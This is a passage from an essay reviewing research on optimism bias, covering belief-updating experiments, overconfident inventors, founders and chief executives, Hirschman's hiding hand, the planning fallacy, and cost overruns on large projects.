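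Other studies compare a person's estimate with an objective standard. Researchers usually put the person's age, habits and test results into a risk calculator built from the records of thousands of patients, and check whether the person's own estimate is lower. A few researchers instead follow people over time to see what happens to them. Klein and two colleagues asked students to estimate their chance of having unplanned sex compared with other students, then asked them six months later whether this had happened.

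Such studies avoid the lung-cancer problem and can identify which people are too optimistic. But a calculator leaves out much of what a person knows, and people misjudge percentages for reasons other than hope, as the guesses about the red counter show. A single outcome can't show that someone was biased, though Klein suggests that a man who predicts he won't get prostate cancer and then gets it was clearly biased.

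This research provides more evidence about the consequences of optimism. Klein reports that people whose optimism was unjustified tended to know less about health risks, pay less attention to new information about them and drink more heavily. Optimistic smokers were less likely to intend to quit. If optimism causes such behaviour, it mostly harms the optimists themselves, and to some extent their sexual partners. But in one study of people with HIV, those who were too optimistic about avoiding AIDS took better care of their health. Nearly all of these findings are correlations, and the optimism may be a result of the behaviour. A smoker who doesn't want to quit, for example, has a motive for deciding that the risk is small.

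### Sharot's belief-updating experiment

In 2011, Sharot and two colleagues published an experiment with a different approach. They tested how people change their minds when they learn the facts. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, describe how the task works:

1. A participant estimates her own chance of experiencing a bad event, such as a robbery.
2. She sees a figure for how often the event happens to people like her. She repeats these two steps for up to 80 events.
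3. She then estimates her own chance of each event again.
4. The researchers calculate how far she moved towards each figure, and compare her response to good news (the event is less likely than she thought) with her response to bad news.

Sharot and her colleagues found that people typically change their estimates of their own risk more after good news than after bad. Suppose a woman puts her chance of some illness at 40%, then sees a figure of 30% and lowers her estimate by nine points, to 31%. If she had started at 20% and seen the same figure, she might have raised her estimate by only four points, to 24%, although she was ten points away both times. Somebody who does this repeatedly will become too optimistic, even if her first estimates were unbiased.

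Shah, Harris, Hahn and two other psychologists disputed this interpretation in 2016. They objected, among other things, that the task can misclassify the news. Suppose a man thinks the average person has a 40% chance of being robbed, but puts his own chance at 10% because he lives in a safe area. He then learns that the true average is 30%. This is good news, because robbery is rarer than he thought, but the standard task would count it as bad news because 30% is higher than his estimate of his own risk.

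The mathematics shows how he should respond. It uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

- His own odds are 1/9 and the odds he gave the average person are 2/3, so he thinks his odds are one-sixth of the average.
- The true average of 30% corresponds to odds of 3/7.
- One-sixth of 3/7 is 1/14, which is a chance of about 7%.

He should therefore lower his estimate from 10% to 7%. A researcher using the standard task would record this as moving the wrong way after bad news, and could mistake his good reasoning for optimism.

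Garrett and Sharot reply that two earlier studies had asked people what they thought the average was and used those answers to classify news as good or bad. People still learned more from good news. Garrett and Sharot also say that the task misclassifies only a small number of answers, but this may depend on the events. In their later study with neutral events, a quarter of the answers changed category.

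Shah and colleagues also simulated people who reason perfectly, and found that they too seemed to learn more from good news than from bad. Garrett and Sharot point out that nearly all of these simulated people believed their risk was lower than average. The simulation set their odds at an average of 0.70 times the average person's odds. In two sets of real data, this ratio averaged 1.12 and 1.55. Ratios close to 1 produce no false bias.

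That reply is weaker than it looks, because averages of ratios are misleading. Someone who thinks she has half the usual odds of one event and twice the usual odds of another has an average ratio of 1.25, though the two beliefs are equal and opposite. Garrett and Sharot acknowledge that the people in their data put their risks below average overall, despite the ratio of 1.12. They have better evidence from calculating how much each of 32 participants should have changed their estimates, which showed that people came closer to the correct response after good news than after bad.

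### Skewed events

When Shah and colleagues tried the task with good events, people seemed to learn more from bad news, the opposite of what Sharot's theory predicts. Garrett and Sharot attribute this to the choice of events, most of which were rare.

Suppose an event happens to 20% of people, and participants guess at random between 0% and 100%. Those who guess too high are 40 points away on average, and those who guess too low are 10 points away. If everybody then moves halfway to the truth, the first group moves 20 points and the second moves five. This looks like optimism if the event is bad, because the group that moved further got good news, and like pessimism if the event is good. Garrett and Sharot ran 1,000 simulations with the events that Shah and colleagues had used, and found a false bias every time. When they used events centred on the middle of the scale, only 5% of simulations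 showed one, about the rate expected by chance.

They then ran a new experiment with 54 everyday events, such as arguing with a relative, that might happen in the next month. They had chosen the events so that the average frequency was 50%. The 142 participants moved by these amounts:

| Type of event | Points moved after good news | Points moved after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Bad events | 10.7 | 6.6 |
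| Good events | 8.7 | 7.8 |

Both differences were statistically significant after Garrett and Sharot controlled for how wrong people's first estimates were and how well they remembered the figures. This is the best evidence for the updating bias, because a skewed list of events can't explain it. But for good events, the difference is less than one percentage point. Garrett and Sharot also excluded 56 of the original 200 people because of possible depression, so the result may not hold for everyone.

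### Neutral events

If hope causes the difference, it should disappear when people don't care about the event. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Optimism where there is none*, using three preregistered studies with 300 people in total. People still seemed to respond unequally to neutral events, which hope can't explain. The results also varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways that Burton and colleagues could not interpret. They concluded that the task itself is flawed.

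Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, objected that Burton and colleagues had again used mostly rare events. They said the main analysis also treated many answers from one person almost as if they came from different people, which makes false positives more likely. They also noted that the combined results left out a fourth experiment, with 200 people. They reanalysed all four experiments together, then ran a new study with 100 people and events centred on the middle of the scale.

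| Method of analysis | All four original experiments (500 people) | New study (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, the usual method | No significant bias (p = 0.07) | No significant bias |
| Ratio of actual to ideal change | No significant bias (p = 0.06) | Significant, in the opposite direction |
| Learning rate | No significant bias (p = 0.06) | Significant, in the opposite direction |
| Difference between ideal and actual change | Significant bias (p = 0.001) | Significant, in the original direction |

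Here p is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no bias. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

Garrett and Sharot describe the new study as a failure to replicate, which is correct under the usual method. But three of the four results for the original data narrowly missed significance, which is weak support for the claim that there was no bias. In the new data, the result depends on the method, which was Burton and colleagues' complaint. Garrett and Sharot had not committed to their plans in advance, so they can't show that they would have preferred the usual method regardless of the result.

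Despite the tone of the exchange, both sides accept that the design of the task can produce an apparent bias where there is none. Garrett and Sharot think their version of the task avoids this, and the regression results support them. The critics chose the other three methods, and Garrett and Sharot dispute how Burton and colleagues applied one of them.

### Updating during the pandemic

In *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues (2025) gave the task to 58 people outside the pandemic and 65 during it. The first group learned more from good news than from bad. This bias faded in the second group, mainly because people made less use of good news. Their answers also came closer to what correct reasoning would produce.

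It is not obvious why a pandemic would remove the bias if it came only from the list of events and the scale, so this result counts in Sharot's favour. However, Khalid and colleagues did not assign people to the two groups at random, and the pandemic also changed people's estimates and made them more confident in the figures they saw. Those changes could also affect any artefacts of the list and scale. People reasoned better when they were less hopeful, although Khalid and colleagues describe the ordinary bias as essential for mental health.

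### What both sides could accept, and how to settle the rest

Both sides could probably accept that people rate themselves less likely than average to suffer rare misfortunes, that this finding alone doesn't show they are too optimistic, and that a list of mostly rare events can make people's updating look biased when it isn't. It remains open whether people believe good things about their future because they want them to be true. They seem to do so sometimes, and to a lesser extent than Weinstein's method suggests, but the evidence for even that depends on a few results, such as Kruger and Burrus's indirect ratings and Garrett and Sharot's everyday events.

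Everyday events allow a better test because the researcher can find out whether they happened. Participants would estimate their chances of experiencing various events in the next month, then report a month later which ones had happened. The researcher would not need to know any individual's true risk, since the average estimate for each event should match the share of participants who experienced it.

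People overestimate the chances of rare events, both good and bad, so a test for optimism should compare good and bad events that turn out to be equally common. Suppose 20% of participants argue with a relative during the month and 20% receive an unexpected gift. If the average estimate was 25% for both, people misjudged the chances but were not optimistic. If it was 18% for the argument and 30% for the gift, they were optimistic.

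The same study could test updating by showing the true frequencies to a random half of the participants. If people resist bad news, their estimates should improve less after bad news than after equally informative good news. Sharot's group and its critics would need to agree on the events, the scale and a single method of analysis before collecting data. A month is too short to test beliefs about cancer or heart disease, so researchers would still need good risk calculators or decades of records for those.

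## Inventors, founders and chief executives

Kahneman suggests, with reservations, that optimism drives progress. For that to be true, overconfident people must attempt things that people who judge their chances accurately would not, and the gains from their successes must outweigh the losses from their failures. Economists have studied this among independent inventors, people who start businesses and the chief executives of large companies. The case for a benefit is strongest for some of the chief executives and weakest for ordinary founders.

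### Inventors who were told to stop

Famous inventors are a poor sample of inventors, because few people write biographies of those who failed. The Canadian Innovation Centre, which assesses for a fee whether an idea is worth developing, has records of both successes and failures. Åstebro (2003), in *The Return to Independent Invention*, calculated the returns on 1,091 inventions by its clients. Only 75 reached the market. Of those, about 60% lost money and six earned returns above 1,400%.

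An investor who had paid for all 1,091 inventions would have earned an average of 11.4% a year before tax. That is more than a risk-free investment pays, but less than the long-run return on high-risk shares or early-stage venture capital funds. The typical inventor had only one idea and lost money.

These returns don't prove that inventors misjudge their chances. An inventor may know that about 7% of inventions reach the market and still want the small chance of a fortune. Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto (2015), in *Skewness seeking*, found that both students and executives took more risk in laboratory gambles when there was a small chance of a large prize. A general love of risk did not explain this. The other explanations they considered were that people give too much weight to good outcomes or to rare ones. People could do either without being wrong about the odds.

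What inventors do after receiving bad news is better evidence of false belief. Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007), in *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, studied inventors whose assessors had advised them to stop, and found that 29% kept spending money and 51% kept spending time. The advice was good, since Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that only five of 411 projects with the assessors' lowest grade reached the market, and none of the five succeeded.

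The inventors were more optimistic and more overconfident than the general population. After being told to quit, optimists spent 166% more than pessimists, but inventors' overconfidence in their own judgement did not affect their spending. Inventors who had already spent a lot also spent more, which economists call the sunk-cost bias. Herz, Schunk and Zehnder (2014), in *How Do Judgmental Overconfidence and Overoptimism Shape Innovative Activity?*, found in an experiment that overoptimistic people innovated more, while people who were too sure of their judgement innovated less. A likely reason for the second result is that people who are certain of what they know see little point in trying anything else.

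So optimism does seem to make inventors persist, as Kahneman says, though the projects they persisted with in this sample were mostly hopeless. The claim that overconfidence drives progress depends on inventors who have a good idea but meet a run of early setbacks, and a study of people whom experts told to stop can't show what optimism does for them.

### Founders who overlook the competition

People who start businesses give themselves better odds than they give others. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 entrepreneurs for a 1988 paper, and 81% of them put their own chance of success at 70% or more, but only 39% gave a business like theirs odds that high. A third said they were certain to succeed.

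In 1999 the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo published an experiment to test whether such beliefs lead people into markets they should avoid. It worked like this:

1. Players in a group of 12 to 16 decided, without talking, whether to enter a market. They knew how many entrants it had room for, which was two, four, six or eight.
2. Each entrant received a rank. In some rounds the ranks were random. In others they depended on skill, such as the player's score on a trivia quiz.
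3. The highest-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, with the most going to the best. Every other entrant lost $10. Players who stayed out neither gained nor lost.

If E players enter a market with room for c, their combined profit is

50 − 10 × (E − c)

A market with room for four therefore breaks even with nine entrants and loses money with ten.

Entrants as a group made money when ranks were random, but when ranks depended on skill, more people entered and profits were lower. The difference was largest in sessions where Camerer and Lovallo had told volunteers in advance that they could earn money by being good at trivia. In those sessions, entrants lost money on average in the rounds ranked by skill.

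The players also guessed how many people would enter each time, and many expected the average entrant to lose money but entered anyway, so they had not simply failed to foresee a crowd. Camerer and Lovallo attribute this to "reference group neglect". The volunteers had come because they were good at trivia, and they didn't allow for their rivals having come for the same reason.

Part of the difference between the two kinds of round may arise because people like betting on themselves, as in Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli's quiz experiments. That could explain why more people entered, but it less easily explains why the effect grew when the rivals were better.

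Later market-entry experiments, including one by Moore and Cain in 2007, found that too many people entered markets where the task was easy, at the expense of markets where it was hard. Moore and Healy's theory of overplacement predicts this pattern, which is a problem for the claim that overconfidence drives progress, because inventing is hard. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, overplacement sends too many people into familiar trades, where they can picture themselves doing well, and too few into difficult ones. Overestimation supports the claim better because it grows with difficulty, and an inventor with no rivals needs only to overrate her own chance of making the invention work.

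### Whether optimistic founders earn less

In *Curb Your Enthusiasm* (2019), Dawson, de Meza and colleagues measured people's optimism before they started a business, so that its failure could not affect the measure. They used a survey of the same British households, repeated every year from 1991 to 2008. Each year, people said whether they expected to be better off, worse off or about the same in a year's time, and whether they were better off than a year before. People who repeatedly expected to be better off, and repeatedly weren't, counted as optimists.

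The sample had 618 employees who later became self-employed business owners and 7,367 who remained employees. Employees one standard deviation more optimistic than average were 1.3 percentage points more likely to start a business, a relative increase of about a fifth.

Once they were self-employed, optimists earned less. Each standard deviation of optimism was associated with £283 less in monthly earnings, about a fifth of the average, after adjusting for what people had earned as employees. Founders with below-average optimism earned 32% more than those with above-average optimism, which means the optimists earned about 24% less, not some 30% less as the paper's abstract says. The £283 estimate has a standard error of £143, so the true difference could be close to zero or as large as £560.

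Among people who stayed in their jobs, each standard deviation of optimism was associated with £48 *more* in monthly earnings. Dawson and colleagues put this down to luck. A person who made a sensible forecast and then had a bad year looks like an optimist in the data, and their earnings tend to recover the following year. Some founders should recover in the same way, which makes the negative result for founders more impressive.

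Dawson and colleagues' main explanation for the founders' low earnings is that optimists start worse businesses. Suppose two employees each earn £1,700 a month, and each has an idea for a business that would pay £1,400. The realist expects £1,400 and keeps her job, while the optimist expects £1,800 and resigns. Optimists could also run their businesses less well, but Dawson and colleagues argue that realists would then earn the most and extreme pessimists would also do badly. They didn't find this pattern, though with 618 founders they might easily have missed it. Under either explanation, the optimist is the one who loses income.

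The people with the worst record of forecasting their own finances earned least. Many founders knowingly accept a lower income to be their own boss, and some hide income from the tax authorities, but neither would obviously explain this pattern. The same measure also predicted divorce, and smokers scored higher on it than non-smokers, so it probably reflects a general tendency to expect good outcomes. Dawson and colleagues had no other psychological measures, so some related trait could be responsible.

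### Options that executives hold too long

The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate looked for overconfidence in how chief executives handle their own money, because chief executives don't fill in questionnaires about it. Companies often pay executives partly in stock options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price, usually the price on the day of the grant. The options typically last ten years, and the executive can use all of them after four.

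Suppose an executive has an option to buy 10,000 shares at $100 each, and the share price rises to $167. She can use the option, sell the shares at once and make $670,000. If she waits, she may make more, but the price may fall below $100 and leave her with nothing. An ordinary investor could reduce that risk by selling the option or betting against the shares, but she can't sell the option, and the law forbids her to bet against her own company. Her salary and reputation already depend on the company, so a cautious person would take the money.

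Malmendier and Tate classify an executive as overconfident if she still holds an option with five years left after the share price has risen by at least 67%. The 67% threshold comes from a model that assumes she has two-thirds of her wealth in company shares and a fairly ordinary dislike of risk. A stricter version, Longholder, counts only executives who keep an option until its final year.

### Overconfident executives and patents

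In *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, Galasso and Simcoe (2010) applied the 67% measure to 290 large American companies from 1980 to 1994. They counted each company's patents and how often later patents cited them, because important inventions usually get more citations. The table gives the difference in total citations between companies with overconfident chief executives and those whose chief executives had used their options in time.

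| What the comparison allows for | Difference in citations |
|---|---|
| Industry and year | +96% |
| Also the company's citations in earlier years | +48% |
| Also company size and the executive's age and tenure | +43% |
| Also past spending on research | +28% |

Half of the difference in the first row disappears once the comparison accounts for what the companies were doing before, so overconfident executives tend to work at companies that already innovate. They also spent about 18% more on research, and the last row means that they got more from each dollar of it. The margin of error for the estimate in that row runs from about 3% to 59%.

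Galasso and Simcoe also looked at 28 companies that replaced a chief executive who was not known to be overconfident with one who was. Citations rose by 55% more than at companies whose new chief executive was not overconfident. The number of patents rose by only 17% more, which could have been chance. This comparison is more reliable than the one across companies, but 28 cases is a small sample. Bereskin and Hsu (2011), in *New Dogs New Tricks*, found that innovation tends to increase after any change of chief executive, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be less reliable.

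Galasso and Simcoe explain the link with a model of executives' careers. Nobody knows whether an executive is talented, and everyone else thinks the chance is one half. A talented executive who tries something new succeeds with probability p, and an untalented one with a smaller probability αp. An overconfident executive believes she is talented with probability ½(1 + o), where o is her degree of overconfidence. She therefore estimates her chance of success as

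½(1 + o)p + ½(1 − o)αp

If talented executives succeed 60% of the time (p = 60%) and untalented ones 30% of the time, an executive who accurately puts her chance of being talented at 50% estimates her chance of success at 45%. One who is 75% sure of her talent (o = 0.5) estimates her chance of success at 52.5%. If she could lose her job by failing, that difference may decide whether she tries.

In the model, strong competition hurts untalented executives most. If they succeed only a tenth as often as talented ones, the two estimates become 33% and 46.5%, and overconfidence matters more. As the model predicts, the link between overconfidence and citations was stronger in industries with low profit margins. It was also stronger when the chief executive doubled as chairman and president, and so had more power to act on her beliefs.

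Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, used later data, from 1993 to 2003, and added a second measure, under which an executive counted as overconfident if more press articles described her with words such as "confident" than with words such as "cautious". With both measures, they found that firms with overconfident chief executives had more patents and citations, but only in innovative industries. The next table uses figures from their *Internet Appendix for "Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?"*, converted into approximate percentages.

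| Measure of overconfidence | Outcome | Innovative industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock options | Patents | +17% | −2% |
| Stock options | Citations | +28% | −6% |
| Press articles | Patents | +36% | −3% |
| Press articles | Citations | +57% | −3% |

All four differences are statistically significant in innovative industries, and none is significant in other industries. Overconfident executives apparently can't create innovation where there is little to discover.

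In their main analysis, Hirshleifer and colleagues called an industry innovative if its average patent received more citations than the average patent in the median industry. By that standard, chemicals and pharmaceuticals qualified in only two of 11 years, while car repair and parking qualified in ten. The table uses a more sensible definition, based on citations per company, and the result still holds.

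Bereskin and Hsu also found a positive association between overconfidence and innovation from 1993 to 2005. Guo, Huang and Lu found the same association for overconfident board members, mostly at companies that were in innovative industries and had overconfident chief executives. The four studies are not independent confirmations, because they all concern American public companies, cover overlapping periods, and rely on patent counts and similar ways of identifying overconfidence.

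### Overconfident executives and acquisitions

Malmendier and Tate had earlier used their measure to study takeovers, in a 2008 paper with less favourable results. They found that overconfident chief executives had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition. When an overconfident executive announced one, the buyer's share price fell by an average of 0.9%, compared with 0.12% for other executives. For a company worth $10 billion, those losses would be $90 million and $12 million.

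Share prices on the day a takeover is announced show what investors expect, and investors can be wrong. Some of the money also isn't lost to society, because when a buyer pays too much, the excess goes to the owners of the company it buys. But combining two companies badly also wastes effort and talent, and the shareholders who pay for the mistake seldom had any say in the deal.

Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest that overconfidence does more harm in acquisitions because executives overestimate their ability to control a larger organisation. Another, simpler reason may be that a listed company already has a market price, and a buyer who pays more than that has to know the company's value better than everyone else trading its shares. A new research project has no market price, so an executive who backs one isn't necessarily outbidding better-informed people.

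The good and bad effects may roughly cancel out for shareholders. In a 2010 draft, Hirshleifer and colleagues found no link between overconfidence and lower sales, lower return on assets or lower market value relative to assets. This is reassuring about the average company, but an average effect of zero could include large gains from research and large losses from takeovers.

### False belief, private knowledge or a taste for risk

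Inside knowledge, for example about next year's products, is unlikely to explain in general why executives keep their options. Malmendier and Tate compared what executives earned from holding their options with what they would have earned by cashing them in and buying an index fund. The executives did no better by waiting, as they should have if they knew something investors didn't.

That test doesn't rule out a taste for risk. An executive who knows her shares will probably do no better than the market, but doesn't mind the risk of holding them, would also earn ordinary returns on average. The 67% threshold is based on a particular level of risk aversion, and anyone less risk-averse could reasonably keep holding past it.

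The best evidence that these executives are overconfident, and don't merely like risk, comes from how they finance investment. An executive who thinks the market undervalues her company has a reason to avoid outside investors that a taste for risk alone wouldn't give her, because selling new shares or borrowing will seem too expensive. Galasso and Simcoe found that research spending rose with the company's available cash under overconfident executives, but found no significant link under other executives. Malmendier and Tate had found the same for investment generally.

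Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What is CEO Overconfidence?*, checked the measure against detailed assessments of executives' personalities. Executives who met the stricter Longholder test had many of the traits that psychologists associate with overconfidence. They also had lower general ability, which makes it harder to argue that talent explains both their confidence and their companies' patents. But Kaplan and colleagues also found that investment depends more on available cash under less able executives, so false beliefs aren't the only possible cause of that pattern. Their results may not carry over fully to the patent studies, which used the looser test. Only 23 Longholders in Galasso and Simcoe's sample ran companies that received a patent.

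The measure probably picks up false beliefs along with some taste for risk, which limits what we can learn about optimism bias from the patent studies. If a taste for risk produced some of the extra patents, a board could get those by hiring an executive who likes risk but judges the odds accurately.

A company could also change how it pays a chief executive whose judgement is accurate. Executives may be too cautious from the shareholders' point of view, because a shareholder can own shares in a hundred companies while an executive has one job to lose. Overconfidence helps by offsetting this caution. A contract that protected executives from being fired when a sensible gamble failed might also offset it, without encouraging them to buy other companies.

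### How a founder's loss can help others

In the arguments so far, the company gains from its executive's mistake. Antonio Bernardo and Ivo Welch proposed a different mechanism in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (2001), in which overconfident people lose by their mistakes and everyone else learns from them. They start by assuming that sensible people copy one another, which hides what each of them knows.

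In a simplified example, people choose one after another between two technologies, A and B, one of which is better. Each person has a private hint that is right 60% of the time, and can see earlier people's choices but not their hints.

- The first two people have hints for A, and both choose A.
- The third has a hint for B. Two hints against one still favour A, so she sensibly ignores hers and chooses A.
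- The fourth learns nothing from her choice, because she would have chosen A whatever her hint was. He is in the same position as she was, so he copies too, as does everyone after him.

If people with evenly balanced evidence follow their own hints, the crowd settles on the better technology with probability 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%. Thousands of later people have useful hints that nobody else learns.

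Now suppose the third person is overconfident and believes her hint is right 75% of the time. The two earlier choices give odds of 2.25 to 1 for A. She thinks her own hint gives odds of 3 to 1 for B, so she chooses B. Her real chance of being right is 40%, compared with 60% if she had copied the others. But people who know that she trusts her own hint can now tell from her choice what it was.

If the first 11 people stubbornly followed only their own hints, each would be right 60% of the time. A sensible twelfth person could count their choices, add his own hint, and be right 75% of the time. A sensible crowd is right 69% of the time, so each of the 11 loses at most nine percentage points by comparison, and each later person gains about six. The gains of about 17 later people would make up for the losses of the first 11.

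The benefit depends on most people not being overconfident. If everybody followed their own hint, each person would be right 60% of the time, and nobody would use the information revealed by other people's choices. The model also requires that others can see what the overconfident person did and know how to interpret it. They learn much less from a founder who fails quietly or whose failure could have had many causes.

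### Whether the gains exceed the losses

None of the studies of inventors, founders or executives totals both the gains and the losses from overconfidence, but they give some idea of where the gains are likely to be large.

For ordinary businesses, the gains to others look small. Dawson and colleagues cite research by Erik Hurst and Benjamin Pugsley, who found that most new businesses start small, stay small and don't innovate. An optimist who opens a sixth café on a street probably teaches others little, and he takes some customers from the other five. Santos Pinto, Dell'Era and Opromolla (2023), in *Can Optimism Solve the Entrepreneurial Earnings Puzzle?*, modelled an economy in which some people overrate their ability as entrepreneurs. In the model, too many of the wrong people run businesses, which raises the price of labour and other inputs and lowers total output. When they fitted the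 model to British data, optimism accounted for more than half of the puzzlingly low earnings of entrepreneurs. The model covers managerial talent but leaves out discoveries by founders that others can copy, so it couldn't have shown a gain of the kind Bernardo and Welch describe.

The inventors who ignored advice are also an unpromising source of such gains. Assessors had predicted their failures, so those failures were less informative. Inventors as a group look more promising, because Åstebro's 1,091 inventions earned a positive return between them, and even modest public benefits from the successful ones would make the whole effort worthwhile. But optimism can't explain all of that return, because some of the inventors would have gone ahead with an accurate view of their chances. These inventors probably had many of the better ideas, since Åstebro found that some types of invention were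 recognisable in advance as having higher returns.

Research at large companies is the strongest case for overconfidence driving progress. Hirshleifer and colleagues still found a link between executives' overconfidence and patent citations after leaving out companies' citations of their own patents. Inventors at other companies were therefore citing the work, which is some evidence that outsiders benefited. But nobody knows what a citation is worth in money, so citations can't be compared directly with the losses from a bad takeover. The results also don't specifically test Bernardo and Welch's model, because the overconfident executives' companies did not appear to be worse off for their research.

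### The failures that nobody counts

Successful founders often credit their success to confidence. Hirshleifer and colleagues quote the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, who lists "unbridled confidence and arrogance" among the key characteristics of business visionaries. He may be right about the visionaries he has met. Suppose 1,000 overconfident founders each start a business with a 1% chance of great success, and 1,000 founders who judge their chances accurately each choose a safer business with a 0.1% chance. About ten of the first group and one of the second will become famous, so about ten of the 11 famous founders will be overconfident. The other 990 or so overconfident founders will not become famous, and nobody will interview them.

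The studies differ in how well they avoid this error, called survivorship bias. Åstebro's sample avoids it well because inventors entered when they asked for an assessment, not when they succeeded. However, it omits inventors who never asked. Dawson and colleagues also measured optimism before results. But businesses that close quickly contribute fewer years of earnings to their data than those that last, so they may have understated the cost of optimism.

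The studies that rely on stock options are more exposed to survivorship bias. An executive must first reach the top of a large public company, and a reckless person may need luck to get there. Researchers can then classify her only if the share price rises by at least 67% while she has options she can exercise. Of the 627 executives in Galasso and Simcoe's sample, 168 were classified as overconfident and 136 as not overconfident. The other 323 could not be classified because they had left too early or their companies' shares had not risen enough.

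Both classified groups therefore consist of people whose companies did well, though perhaps in different ways. If overconfident executives gamble on new technology, those whose shares rose are largely those whose gambles succeeded, and their companies will have impressive patents. Those whose gambles failed are among the 323 unclassified executives. Comparing only the successful executives would then show a benefit from overconfidence even if it made the average company no more inventive. Galasso and Simcoe got similar results when they counted all 323 as not overconfident, but they concede that they had no justification for doing this, and it puts the overconfident executives whose gambles failed in the wrong group.

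They also found that the extra citations appeared only after an executive had first held on to her options. They take this as evidence that patents weren't making executives overconfident. The timing fits less well with the idea that overconfidence is a lasting trait that causes innovation, since an executive with that trait should have been innovating before the share price rose. The rising share price may have made some of these executives overconfident, or given them the freedom to spend more on research.

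The press measure avoids part of the problem, because a journalist can call an executive confident at any share price. But Hirshleifer and colleagues acknowledge that journalists probably do so more often when a company is doing well. When the researchers allowed for five years of past share returns, the results for the press measure held up. The option measure's results weakened when all companies were included, but its links with patents and citations remained in innovative industries. The researchers argue that this test is too strict, since some of the past returns may reflect investors' approval of an innovative new chief executive.

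Researchers could avoid much of this by measuring executives' beliefs when they are appointed. They could ask each new chief executive to forecast the company's sales, costs and research results, as the British survey asked people about their own finances. They could then follow all of them, including those fired within two years.

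## Large projects begun on low cost estimates

It is hard to measure the net effect of overconfident founders and executives on everyone else. Large public projects are easier to judge, because planners have to state in advance the costs and benefits they expect. These projects usually cost more than planned. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that underestimating the difficulties is often fortunate, because planners who knew them would have refused some projects that turned out well.

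### Hirschman's hiding hand

Hirschman studied 11 development projects financed by the World Bank. His best-known example is the Karnaphuli paper mill in East Pakistan (now Bangladesh). According to *The principle of the hiding hand* (Hirschman, 1967), the mill opened in 1953 to make paper from the bamboo forests upriver. In the mill's seventh year, the bamboo flowered, which it does only once every 50 to 70 years, and then died. The mill lost about 85% of its raw material, because the dead stems fell apart on their way down the river and new shoots needed years to grow.

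The managers first imported pulp, which was expensive. Then they set up an organisation to collect bamboo from villages across East Pakistan. They also cut other timber nearby and began testing faster-growing plants on six square miles. Hirschman thought the mill might end up with a more varied supply than its planners had intended.

Hirschman argued from such cases that people generally underestimate how well they will cope with trouble, because they can't foresee their own creativity. If they also saw the trouble clearly, they would turn down projects they could have completed. He therefore thought it better for them to underestimate both the trouble and their ability to cope with it, and he called whatever conceals the trouble the "hiding hand".

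Suppose planners expect a dam to cost £100 million and bring benefits worth £120 million. It costs £150 million, but the engineers find new customers for the electricity, and the benefits come to £170 million. Planners who had foreseen the extra cost but not the new customers would have rejected the dam, even though its benefits exceeded its cost by £20 million.

Hirschman also thought the trouble had to come late, when people had put in too much money and prestige to give up. The same persistence kept Åstebro's inventors spending on hopeless ideas, and Hirschman knew it was dangerous. He described the hiding hand as a crutch for planners who lack confidence, and hoped they would soon learn to take risks without it. Until then, he wrote, they had to be "rather lucky" to stumble into problems they could solve.

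The mill is a poor example of useful optimism. Hirschman himself says the flowering was probably unforeseeable, so the planners' estimate may have been reasonable given the evidence they had. The mill also later fared badly, and Lavagnon Ika, one of Hirschman's defenders, has called it "a disastrous development failure".

### The planning fallacy

In 1979, Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's confidence that their own project will go to plan, even when they know that most similar projects have run late. They suggested that planners underestimate difficulties because they think through the steps of the task and neglect how long similar tasks have taken.

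Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked students finishing their honours theses when they would hand them in. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. They also estimated how long they would take if everything went as badly as possible. These estimates averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished within their own worst-case estimate.

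Buehler and his co-authors then tested whether thinking about the past would help. They gave 123 students one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the computer recorded when each student finished. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled when they had finished similar assignments, which was typically about a day before the deadline. A third group did this and also worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and described how that might happen.

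| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time | Average size of error, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Linked them to the new task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Recalling the past made no significant difference on its own. Linking the past to the new task removed the optimism, but the predictions were off by as much as before, because the students now guessed too late about as often as too early. Removing bias from forecasts makes them right on average, but a planner still doesn't know which projects will run late.

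### Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's test

Hirschman's argument holds only if unexpected benefits make up for the unexpected costs. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, checked this in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015), using 2,062 projects from 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013.

They divided each project's actual cost, adjusted for inflation, by the estimate planners had made when they decided to build. They did the same for benefits, measured by first-year use, such as the number of passengers or the amount of electricity. A figure of 1 means the estimate was correct. Most projects had data on only costs or only benefits, so the last column covers the 327 that had both.

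| Type of project | Actual cost ÷ estimate | Actual benefit ÷ estimate | Benefit figure higher than cost figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 | 18% |
| Rapid bus lines | 1.41 | 0.42 | 0% |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 | 17% |
| Tunnels | 1.36 | 0.81 | 21% |
| Power plants | 1.36 | 0.94 | 26% |
| Buildings | 1.36 | 0.99 | 28% |
| Bridges | 1.32 | 0.96 | 38% |
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 | 25% |
| All | 1.39 | 0.90 | 22% |

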